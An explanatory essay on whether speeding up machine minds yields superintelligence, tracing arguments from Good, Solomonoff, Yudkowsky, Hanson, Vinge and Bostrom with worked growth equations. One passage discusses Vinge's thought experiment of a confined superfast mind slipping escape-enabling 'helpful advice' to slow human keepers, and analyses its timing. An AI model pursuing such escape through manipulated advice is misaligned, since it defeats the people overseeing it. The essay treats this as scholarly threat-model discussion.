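# Whether faster machine minds lead to superintelligence, from Good (1965) to Chalmers (2010)

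## Good's intelligence explosion and what he said about speed

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a few writers have argued that once people build a machine that thinks as well as they do, superintelligence will soon follow, because the machine can work on its own successors. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ray Solomonoff in 1985, Vernor Vinge in 1993 and David Chalmers in 2010 then asked what part speed might play. Computers get faster, so a machine that matches a person today could do the same thinking in half the time a few years later, and perhaps that would be enough to lead to superintelligence.

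Whether a machine surpasses a person depends on what counts as surpassing. A machine might think the same thoughts faster, run as a large number of copies, or think thoughts that no person could manage at any speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these possibilities separately in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo follows Bostrom in defining a speed superintelligence as one that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the other two. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, and need not be faster than humans at anything else.

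### Speed, copies and growth

Serial speed is how fast one step follows another, and parallelism is how many steps happen at once. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes nearly 17 minutes on a machine that does one step per second. If the steps are independent, 1,000 such machines can finish it in a second, and so can one machine that runs 1,000 times faster. If every step needs the result of the step before, the fast machine still finishes in a second, but the thousand slow ones take nearly 17 minutes because only one can work at a time. One fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but many slow machines can't always replace a fast one, because some steps have to wait for earlier results.

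Subjective time is time as the thinker experiences it. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one has 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Its surroundings do not speed up with it, so it waits 1,000 subjective days, or almost three years, for a one-day experiment. *Superintelligence 5* mentions a suggestion from Bostrom's book that the fast mind could partly remedy this by being very tiny or living in a virtual world.

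Claims about explosions also require distinguishing two kinds of growth. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its own size, *dx/dt = ax*. If it starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it passes 1,000 after a century and a million after two, but it never becomes infinite. In finite-time divergence, the percentage growth rate also rises. The simplest case is *dx/dt = ax²*, with the solution *x = x₀/(1 − ax₀t)*, which becomes infinite at *t = 1/(ax₀)*. If *x* starts at 1 and *a* is one twentieth per year, *x* reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after fifteen and 8 after seventeen and a half, and grows without bound as year twenty approaches. The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first ten years.

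A model that diverges can fit the past very well and still be wrong about the future. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, retells the most famous case. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues assumed that people who communicate make each other more productive, so a larger population grows at a higher rate. Their formula was roughly 180 billion people divided by the years left until late 2026. That gives 3 billion with sixty years to go, 6 billion with thirty, and infinity on the day. It matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent. A month before the date, the world held about 8.3 billion people. When a model like this predicts infinity, some assumption has to fail before the date arrives, but the formula doesn't show which one or when.

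Mathematicians call a point where a function blows up, or otherwise stops behaving, a singularity. The word entered this subject through John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In his 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it mentions neither thinking machines nor a date. It also does not clearly predict infinite growth, because in the technical sense a function has no limit, finite or infinite, as it approaches an essential singularity, though the two friends may have been using the term loosely. In his essay *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge tied the word to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

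### The argument of 1965

Good had trained at Cambridge and broken codes at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing was a colleague. The paper that made his argument famous, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers* and grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of it concerns memory, meaning and the organisation of the brain. The explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning, and its steps are these:

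1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

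The argument depends on the machine's ability to design. Speed is not part of any step, though a machine that surpasses people at everything would presumably also be fast. The third step is also less secure than it looks. By definition the machine designs better than any one person, but it may not be able to improve on itself, because its own design may have been the work of thousands of people. Good himself expects no such machine to reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". One might reply that a machine that can "far surpass" any person might also surpass a large team, or that it could run as many copies of itself as the team had members. Both replies are reasonable, but the second depends on adding more minds, whereas the original argument depended only on a better one.

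The fourth step assumes that the improvement keeps going, a premise that Chalmers later stated explicitly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successor 110, the next 115, and the next 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every generation would design a better one, but none would ever reach 120. Good didn't address this possibility when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

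The steps also contain no unit of time, so the reasoning would be the same whether a generation took an afternoon or forty years. Later readers have tended to supply a rate. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article from the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk (CSER), describes the explosion as "an exponential increase in self-generating machine intelligence", a definite growth law that Good's statement of the argument does not include. In *New report*, which presents a paper on the economics of the explosion, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that hardly anyone has tried to treat Good's thesis formally. Yudkowsky thinks the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a mind gains when it uses its ability to improve itself.

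Good does answer two objections, one about motive and one about money. The first comes from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by gradually acquiring new equipment. The second comes from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man when people can make human brains by the usual method. Good agrees that a machine with only ordinary intellectual ability would be uneconomical, but he thinks it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

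He offers no evidence for the doubling, which is a strong claim. In the same section he prices an artificial neuron at ten dollars and the simulation of a whole brain at about a hundred billion dollars, so at those prices twice the budget would buy twice the neurons. If the extra money doubled the machine's speed instead, the machine would get two subjective years per calendar year, which is useful but far short of his definition of ultraintelligence. He probably had a bigger brain in mind, although he knew that size was a poor guide to intelligence. After noting that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, he adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!"

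### A million-fold advantage and why it might not be enough

Good first discusses speed when he considers how to build the machine. He expects large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and he puts their eventual advantage over the brain in pulse rate at a factor of "say a million". He weighs this against the structure of the cerebral cortex, which has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another), and which works in parallel "to an extent out of all proportion to any existing computer". He does not treat the million as a ratio of thinking speeds, which would mean that the machine could do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

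Good leaves the arithmetic to the reader. If a computer runs at a billion pulses per second and is a million times faster than a neuron, then a neuron fires at most about a thousand times per second. Five billion neurons at that rate produce five trillion firings per second. A computer that handles one firing per pulse, one at a time, would need 5,000 seconds to reproduce one second of cortical activity. So a machine whose parts are a million times faster than neurons would think 5,000 times more slowly than the person it imitates. This estimate is crude. It assumes that every neuron constantly fires at its top rate, which exaggerates the slowdown, but it also ignores synapses, and counting those separately would make the slowdown thousands of times larger.

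Good therefore concludes that an ultraintelligent machine will probably need to be "ultraparallel". He suggests that each artificial neuron might carry a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected when tuned to nearly the same frequency, and learning would consist of sharpening the tuning.

Good's next reason concerns memory. He estimates that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the 1960s could already store that many. The hard part is finding the right statement at the right moment, and he guesses that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with the brain at recall.

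He then doubts his own conclusion. The brain works extremely well even though neurons are unreliable and some die during a lifetime, so it must use many more neurons than it would need if none of them ever failed. A computer made of reliable components would not need this redundancy, and might need far fewer operations per second than the brain performs. By the rough calculation above, a serial machine would match the brain if 5,000 neurons were doing the work of one perfect component. Good thinks it "just possible" that ultraparallel working will not be essential, although he dislikes the waste of leaving most of a machine's parts idle. For the rest of the paper he assumes a parallel machine, with an ordinary fast computer attached for the more formal operations. By the concluding section he no longer mentions the doubt, and writes that the first ultraintelligent machine "will need to be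 ultraparallel".

Good gives speed a little more credit in a passage on the partnership of people and computers in chess. He assigns speed and accuracy in routine calculation to the machine and imagination to the human player, but adds that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, since ideas that take an amateur some imagination are routine for a master. A machine that was only quick at routine might therefore look imaginative, even to its programmer. Good says that similar comments apply to other thought processes. If so, some of what seems to be better thinking is fast thinking that draws on a large memory. He does not develop the point, and it falls well short of the claim that speed is all a machine needs.

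Later writers often list Good as a source of the speed idea. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early thinking about machine superintelligence, cites Good's papers in the same line as Vinge's and Yudkowsky's. This grouping is fair for the intelligence explosion but misleading for speed, because Good does not claim that a human-level machine would become ultraintelligent by running faster. His best-known remark about speed is part of an argument that fast components will probably not make up for a serial design. He also does not consider building the parallel machine out of the fast components. That machine would keep the brain's architecture and run it perhaps a million times faster, which would make it a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

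### The earlier lecture, and the forecasts

Good had described the explosion before 1965. He gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which was printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it he described a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that people could use to design an even better one. Good said that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He said that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

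In the lecture, Good also discusses how long the transition would take, which the 1965 argument does not cover. He thinks it probable that no mechanical brain will be really useful until it is near a "critical size". In that case, the world would go from having no good machines to having an abundance of excellent ones after only "a very short transition period", because machines above the critical size would be useful enough to design others. He doesn't give a figure for "very short", but he thinks people could lengthen the transition by first simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers, which would give them a chance to adapt.

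The million-fold figure also appears in the lecture, a page earlier, where Good weighs whether anyone can build an artificial brain at all. The enormous number of neurons in the cortex counts against it. In favour, he notes that within ten years electronic units may be more reliable than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast, as well as small and cheap. He treats speed as a reason to think the first machine can be built, and does not use it to explain why the explosion, once begun, should be quick.

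Good's dates were also for the first machine. In the lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. This guess assumed that one would be built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1965 he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades, but none had been built when the century ended.

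## Solomonoff and Yudkowsky on computers that speed up their own improvement

Good's argument includes no estimate of how long an explosion would take. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who had spent his career on the mathematics of machine learning, added a timescale based on the price of computers. Computing power had been getting cheaper at a steady exponential rate because people worked on it. If machines could do that work, cheaper computers would mean more workers, and prices would fall faster. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a version in which the workers become faster instead of more numerous. Both versions require only a machine as capable as a person and the continuation of a trend that engineers had already kept up for decades.

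### Solomonoff's milestones

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) lists seven milestones on the way to very intelligent machines. Milestone A was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth, where the modern field of AI began. B is a general theory of problem solving that covers learning and invention. C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and D is one that can read almost any English text and absorb what it reads. E is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in particular fields, such as mathematics and science. F is a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and G is one with many times that capacity.

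Solomonoff thought B was the bottleneck and could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, though 2 to 25 was much more likely. C and D might follow within five or ten years, and E a few years later. After that, he expected the rate of progress to depend on hardware prices. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but the next would cost little to train because its makers could copy the first one's memory. He therefore thought they could get from E to F in only about ten years by building ten thousand duplicates.

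### The model

For the step from F to G, Solomonoff wrote down two equations. They use these symbols:

- *t* is the time in years from the starting point.
- *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, as a multiple of its size at the start, so *c* = 1 when *t* = 0.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start.
- *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. *R* = 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting prices, to buy the equivalent of the entire original community.
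- *A* is a constant that fixes how quickly a community of size 1 makes computing cheaper.

The first equation is *dc/dt = Rx*, which means that the community grows by whatever the budget buys. The second is *d(ln x)/dt = Ac*, which means that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers in the community. Solomonoff assumed that costs were already halving every four years. A community of size 1 should reproduce that trend, which gives *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. A community of size 2 would then halve costs every two years.

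To combine the equations, note that the second one is the same as *dx/dt = Acx*. The first one says that *x* = (1/*R*) *dc/dt*, and putting this in place of *x* on the right gives *dx/dt* = (*A/R*) *c dc/dt*. Integrating both sides from the starting point gives *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*). Multiplying by *R* turns the left side back into *dc/dt*:

*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*

At the start *c*² − 1 is zero, so the community grows at the rate *R*. If *R* is zero, nobody buys artificial researchers, and *c* stays at 1 while computers keep getting cheaper at the old rate. If *R* is positive, however small, *c* rises above 1 and the squared term starts to grow. Once *c* is large, the equation is almost exactly *dc/dt* = (*A*/2)*c*², whose solution reaches infinity at a definite date *T*. Solomonoff gave *T* for three levels of spending, and his figures are slightly higher than exact integration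 gives.

| *R* | *T* as printed (years) | *T* by exact integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The discrepancies do not affect the argument. More surprisingly, the table shows that cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because a smaller budget delays the point at which the feedback takes over but has little effect after that.

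With *R* = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before its size becomes infinite in the model. If the community's growth had no effect on prices and computing kept getting cheaper at the old rate, the community would be only about 4.3 times its original size after eleven years.

### The infinity point

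In 1985, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million, so an artificial community of ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand over forty years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would buy a tenth of a community annually at the 2025 price, so *R* = 0.1. What Solomonoff called the "infinity point" would come eleven years later, near 2036.

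That date assumes the software exists by 2025. On his slowest schedule it would not, since B alone could take until 2035 and E might not arrive until the late 2040s. But late software would make the explosion more sudden, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If the loop began in 2048, the same $10 million a year would buy more than five communities at the starting price, and the model would reach infinity in about two years instead of eleven.

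Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He worried about the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. The fall had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to last for "several more orders of magnitude", but said that beyond those there was only faith based on past performance. He concluded only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, which he counted as reaching Milestone G.

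Even the hundredfold claim depends on a steep fall in hardware prices. By the formula for *x*, computing must be about 8,700 times cheaper than at the start for the community to reach size 100. The price would have to halve thirteen times in eleven years, whereas the old trend would give fewer than three halvings. A machine equivalent to a human brain would cost $10,000 in 2025 and a little over a dollar by the time the community had grown a hundredfold. The total fall from 1985 would be nearly seven orders of magnitude, so Solomonoff's warning may apply well before the infinity point.

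After finishing the paper, Solomonoff added two points with opposite effects on his timeline. His price for brain-equivalent hardware might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which at his rate of halving would delay everything by roughly six to thirteen years. But he might also have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community, by at least as large a factor. Scientists communicate mostly in words, which carry little information, while the parts of one large machine could have rapid access to each other "in all conceivable detail". His motto for this was that two experts do better sharing one head than sharing a room. Multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* should therefore multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*.

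### More researchers or faster ones

In Solomonoff's equations, *c* counts researchers. Nothing in the equations makes an artificial researcher in the eleventh year think faster than one in the first, and they don't include subjective time. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers credits Solomonoff's paper with setting out the argument for a "speed explosion". He adds in a footnote that the paper also discusses a "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of artificial AI researchers, which describes the equations better.

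In Chalmers's defence, hardware equivalent to a hundred brains could run a hundred researchers at normal speed or, if its design allowed, one researcher a hundred times faster. *c* can then be read as the amount of research done per year, however the machines divide it up. But the two uses are interchangeable only when the work divides into independent steps. If a new chip takes a hundred week-long steps that must be done in order, a hundred researchers still need about two years, while one researcher at a hundred times the speed needs a week. In Solomonoff's second equation, doubling the community always halves the halving time, whether or not the steps are independent.

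### Two subjective years

The version with faster researchers began as a reply to Robin Hanson, an economist. Hanson had written to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for advanced technology, that smarter beings might not improve themselves any faster than duller ones, because getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each improvement took longer than the last. Yudkowsky (1996) replied on the list on 16 November that greater speed would be enough, without any gain in intelligence, through a "recursive Moore's Law". Moore's Law is strictly an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, but in these discussions it means the regular doubling of computing power in general.

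The argument starts from the premise that computing power doubles every two years because researchers put in two years of work. Each doubling therefore takes two *subjective* years. Once the researchers are computers, each doubling also doubles their speed, so the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing power goes to infinity four years after computers match human researchers.

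The sum assumes that the researchers work at a constant speed until each doubling is complete, then all move to the new machines at once. If they upgraded continuously, they would reach infinite speed sooner. Let *s* be their speed as a multiple of human speed and *y* the subjective years they have spent. Then *s* = 2^(*y*/2), because speed doubles every two subjective years, and *dy/dt = s*, because they experience *s* subjective years per calendar year. Together these give *ds/dt* = ((ln 2)/2)*s*², the squared equation again, and *s* becomes infinite after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, calendar years.

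This loop requires each generation of computers to arrive in half the time of the one before, without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later analysis of such feedback loops, concludes more generally that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time taken to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. In Yudkowsky's series, the tenth doubling has to be finished in about a day and a half, including everything that was originally done in two years, such as building any new factory.

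Yudkowsky published a longer version, the essay *Staring Into The Singularity*, two days after the message. Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, gave a dated variant that used a doubling time of eighteen months, which shortens the wait to three years. He assumed that the brain performs 10^17 operations per second and that the computers of the day performed 10^12. Closing that gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or 25 years, and adding the three-year wait puts the singularity at approximately 2025. In the same letter, he called the arguments "totally implausible" as they stood. He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not grow to outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think.

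### Hanson's objections

Hanson (1996) replied to the first message within a day. He wrote that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power would double every two subjective years.

William Kitchen, another correspondent on the list, thought the first objection failed. Kitchen (1996) pointed out that the scenario begins when computers already have roughly human intelligence, and argued that speed alone would be enough from there. This is right as far as the arithmetic goes, because the loop requires its researchers to be competent at chip design and then to get faster, but not to get smarter.

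Kitchen agreed with the second objection because the move from two years to two subjective years assumes that only the computers had changed, not the designers. Designers had been using computers to design computers for decades, through simulators, layout tools and programs that check a circuit against the rules. There were also many more designers than before. The effective intelligence working on the problem had therefore been rising all along, and it had produced a steady doubling time rather than a shrinking one. Kitchen expected machine researchers to continue the pattern, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

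Hanson returned to the argument two years later, in a discussion of Vinge's singularity on the same list. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) called Yudkowsky's essay the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, then tried to work out what drove improvements in hardware. One candidate was the thinking power of humanity as a whole, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved. Another was the thinking power devoted to computer hardware, but that had grown enormously over half a century without a proportional drop in the doubling time. He also did not think that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

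These objections count more against Solomonoff than against Yudkowsky. Solomonoff's second equation implies that twice as many researchers make computing cheaper twice as fast, which Hanson denied. Yudkowsky's claim was about researchers who experience two years in one calendar year. No researcher has ever run at double speed, so the number of researchers in the past is only indirect evidence about his claim.

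Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, and that "Recursive Moore's Law" did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for assuming that the eighteen-month doubling would continue forever, or that artificial researchers would have exactly human abilities and the human doubling time. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, any increase in intelligence. He still thought it useful as a "least-case argument", a minimum that real events would exceed.

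Hanson also objected to using the scenario as a lower bound. He argued that it might be too pessimistic in the ways Yudkowsky listed but far too optimistic in others, so anyone who wanted to use it that way had to answer the criticisms first. Hanson was clearly right, because leaving out some things that would speed progress up does not produce a minimum if the scenario also leaves out things that would slow it down. Yudkowsky declined to offer growth equations, saying that he had enough confidence in his rough models and would not dress them in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear".

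### Engineers who run on their own chips

Ten years later Yudkowsky did write an equation, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), and with it the best statement of the case. He starts with compound interest. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income is now $100,500, and his total earnings still rise in a straight line. For them to grow exponentially, he must keep reinvesting the interest. Yudkowsky suggests testing whether a process feeds on itself by adding extra money from outside and seeing whether the rate of growth responds.

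Yudkowsky applied the test to Intel. People often said that Moore's Law was already self-reinforcing, because chip engineers use computers. He imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use without learning how the machines worked. He guessed that "not all that much happens". The doubling time might go from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers and to seventeen with the newer ones, because computing power was not what held the engineers back.

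Yudkowsky said he had never worked at Intel. A reader who had worked there replied that chip design would go hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future, but that the many physical experiments needed to develop the manufacturing process would not. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how heavily the engineers relied on simulating the physics of their chips. This somewhat supports Kitchen's objection, because it means the historical doubling time already included a good deal of help from faster computers.

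The engineers could instead be *uploads*, human minds running as software, who run on the chips their own factories produce. If they were given chips from six doublings ahead, again without the knowledge of how to make them, their civilisation would progress 64 times faster by the calendar. They would notice little except that the planets seemed to move more slowly. Each new generation of chips would give them more time to work in each calendar year, whereas it gives engineers who only use computers a better tool.

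The mathematics is a change of clock. In a world of ordinary humans, suppose that computer speed grows as *s* = *e*^*t*, with the units of time chosen to remove the constants. This might be because speed depends on the calendar, or because it depends on the subjective time that researchers have spent. All past data fit both equally well, since the two kinds of time have always passed at the same rate. But the orbits of the planets do not cause chips to improve, and research does, so Yudkowsky puts subjective time *y* in place of *t*. The uploads live through subjective time at the speed of their computers, which gives

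*dy/dt = e^y*, with the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

where *C* is a constant set by the starting conditions. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity. This is the continuous version of the 1996 argument in different units.

This version of the argument is much harder to dismiss than the 1996 one because it doesn't depend on Moore's Law. *R*(*y*) now stands for whatever computer speed *y* years of research would produce in the ordinary human world, so it already reflects dead ends and any increase in the difficulty of research. The uploads' history then follows *dy/dt* = *R*(*y*). If chips would have stagnated for ten years, the uploads also stagnate for ten years of their own time, but if they are running 64 times faster than humans, the delay lasts only eight weeks by the calendar.

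*R* does not have to be exponential for speed to reach infinity at a finite date. If speed would have grown only as the square of the time spent on research, the equation becomes *dy/dt = y*², and its solution still reaches infinity in finite time. If speed would have grown linearly, the result is exponential growth, and slower than linear growth gives slower than exponential growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found the same sensitivity in many growth models, where even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Yudkowsky accepted that most self-improving systems would not take off this way, and that no real one could perform infinite computation in finite time. If *R* levels off at a physical limit, so does the uploads' speed, and the remaining question is how far that limit is above human speed.

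The argument is this general because it speeds up everything. Yudkowsky has to assume that the rest of the economy runs on the same chips as the engineers, including the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories. He also assumes that robots keep pace, so that the uploaded engineers can act and measure as fast as they think. If the robots fell behind, he notes, the relevant curve would be progress in sensors and manipulators instead of processors. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and omitted the usual ingredients of even the simplest models of economic growth.

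Yudkowsky did not claim that the scenario was realistic. He expected that people would also make more researchers as computing got cheaper, as Hanson preferred to emphasise, and that someone would soon try to make the uploads more intelligent. By his own standards the scenario was not very interesting, because the minds in it only get faster. He wrote that better minds, larger minds, faster minds and more numerous minds all scale differently, and that a chimpanzee given a hundred years could not do what a human does in ninety-five.

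## Vinge and Chalmers on why speed is not intelligence

Fifteen years before Yudkowsky's remark about the chimpanzee, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the same point about a dog. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would involve "more than cranking up the clock speed", though he admits it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

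### The prisoner and the dog

The distinction comes up in an argument about whether people could confine a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, thought they could, and that they could still use its results safely. Vinge disagreed. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in at home, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to an escape.

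At that rate, a thousand years pass for the prisoner in under nine hours of the masters' time. But the masters also act as slowly as they think. If they need an hour to read a piece of advice and follow it, the prisoner waits 114 years for the result. The prisoner can devise a plan in a few years, but can't carry it out in that time unless the masters have connected the prisoner to something faster than themselves.

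Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out in "a few weeks of outside time". At a million-fold speedup, three weeks would be about 57,000 subjective years. He gives no reason for this guess, but a later passage on immortality suggests one. He writes that after a few thousand years, a mind that stays at the same capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. On this estimate, a mind sped up a million-fold would be repeating itself after about 26 hours, the time it would take to live three thousand subjective years.

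Both figures are guesses, and the limit may not matter much if the mind is software. Its operators could save a copy at the start, stop the running mind after fifty subjective years, and then start the saved copy with its predecessor's notes. No mind would run long enough to go stale, and work would pass from one to the next as it does between generations of scholars.

Vinge uses the example of a dog to argue that even a fast mind that never tired would lack something. He asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" and clearly expects the answer no. With more time, the dog would have more of the thoughts that dogs have, but it would never reach a proof in geometry. By analogy, there may be thoughts that no human could reach in any amount of time.

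Vinge adds in parentheses that "we might see something different" if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first and then ran it fast. *Technological Singularity*, the slightly changed version printed in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, unfortunately omits this qualification, which shows that Vinge's complaint is only about speeding up a design that stays the same. Speed multiplies what a mind's design allows, so a better design run fast would benefit from both.

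Vinge also says in the paper that people can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thinks machines that ran such simulations much faster would bring a change as radical as the one that separates humans from the lower animals. Speed seems to be enough here, which fits less well with the dog example. One can reconcile the two passages by noting that our ancestors first had to acquire the ability to imagine possibilities, and that the gain in speed followed from it. But Vinge doesn't say this, and faster simulation by itself would not be a new ability of that kind.

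Vinge describes strong superhumanity in terms of how minds are connected. Strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Running human minds faster would provide none of this. If two people run a million times faster, they also talk a million times faster, but explaining an idea still takes them as much subjective time as before. Higher bandwidth would reduce the time spent explaining relative to the time spent thinking, which is also why Solomonoff preferred two experts sharing a head to two sharing a room.

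### What a fast human could do

Nick Bostrom took up the dog in 1997, while he was writing a paper on superintelligence. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if someone simply sped it up enough, and whether a dog's would. His case for the human has three steps:

1. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out any computer program by hand.
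2. Whatever a finite superintelligence does, some program could do.
3. A person who ran fast enough and followed that program could therefore do whatever the superintelligence does.

He then extends the argument to poodles. A trainer teaches twenty of them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough to carry out a computer's basic operations. The trainer then uploads their brains to a computer the size of a planet, where they execute the program one instruction at a time. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock.

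The joke shows what is wrong with this as an argument for speed. The poodles contribute only reliable switching, and all the genius comes from a program somebody else wrote. A person who follows the program without understanding it contributes no more than the poodles. The process would also be absurdly slow. Suppose the person performs one operation per second and the program needs 10^17 operations for each second of thought, the figure Yudkowsky assumed for a human brain in 1996. One second of the superintelligence's thinking would then take the person about three billion subjective years, or three thousand calendar years with a million-fold speedup.

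Yudkowsky replied the same evening that the answer depends on the definition of intelligence. A fast enough brain qualifies if intelligence means the amount of computation, but not if it means "smartness", as he had defined that word in his essay on the singularity. A transhumanist *FAQ* drafted in 1998 agreed with Vinge that a dog would never become equivalent to a human at any speed. It was more cautious about humans, attributing to "some people" the view that there could be minds no human brain could match however fast it ran, and it warned that the distinction between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

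A better reply to Vinge than the poodles is that a fast human might write the program, even though a fast dog never could. People already do science, invent notations that make hard problems easier, and design machines, and a thousand years of human living has produced a great deal of insight that nobody had at the start. Dogs have no comparable record. Vinge's analogy therefore works only if human thought also has a ceiling that more time would not raise, and he does not argue for this. The reply has a weakness, since those thousand years of progress involved many people and many experiments, and one fast mind would have neither.

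By 2014 Bostrom was treating speed as a form of superintelligence in its own right. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book in which an emulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is fair, because a four-hour afternoon at that speed is equivalent to four and a half years. At a million-fold, the same ratio Vinge used, the emulation does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day.

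Whether this counts as superintelligence depends on whether the test has a deadline. If a thesis is due this evening, the emulation will always beat a person, but a good student with five years might write one just as good. Vinge's strong superhumanity is about what a mind could do with no deadline.

Bostrom also gives a reason why the difference might not matter for long. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast human who cannot think a superhuman thought might still build something that can. But this assumes that human-level minds have the ability to design better ones given enough time, and speed shortens the wait only if they do.

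### Where speed enters Chalmers's argument

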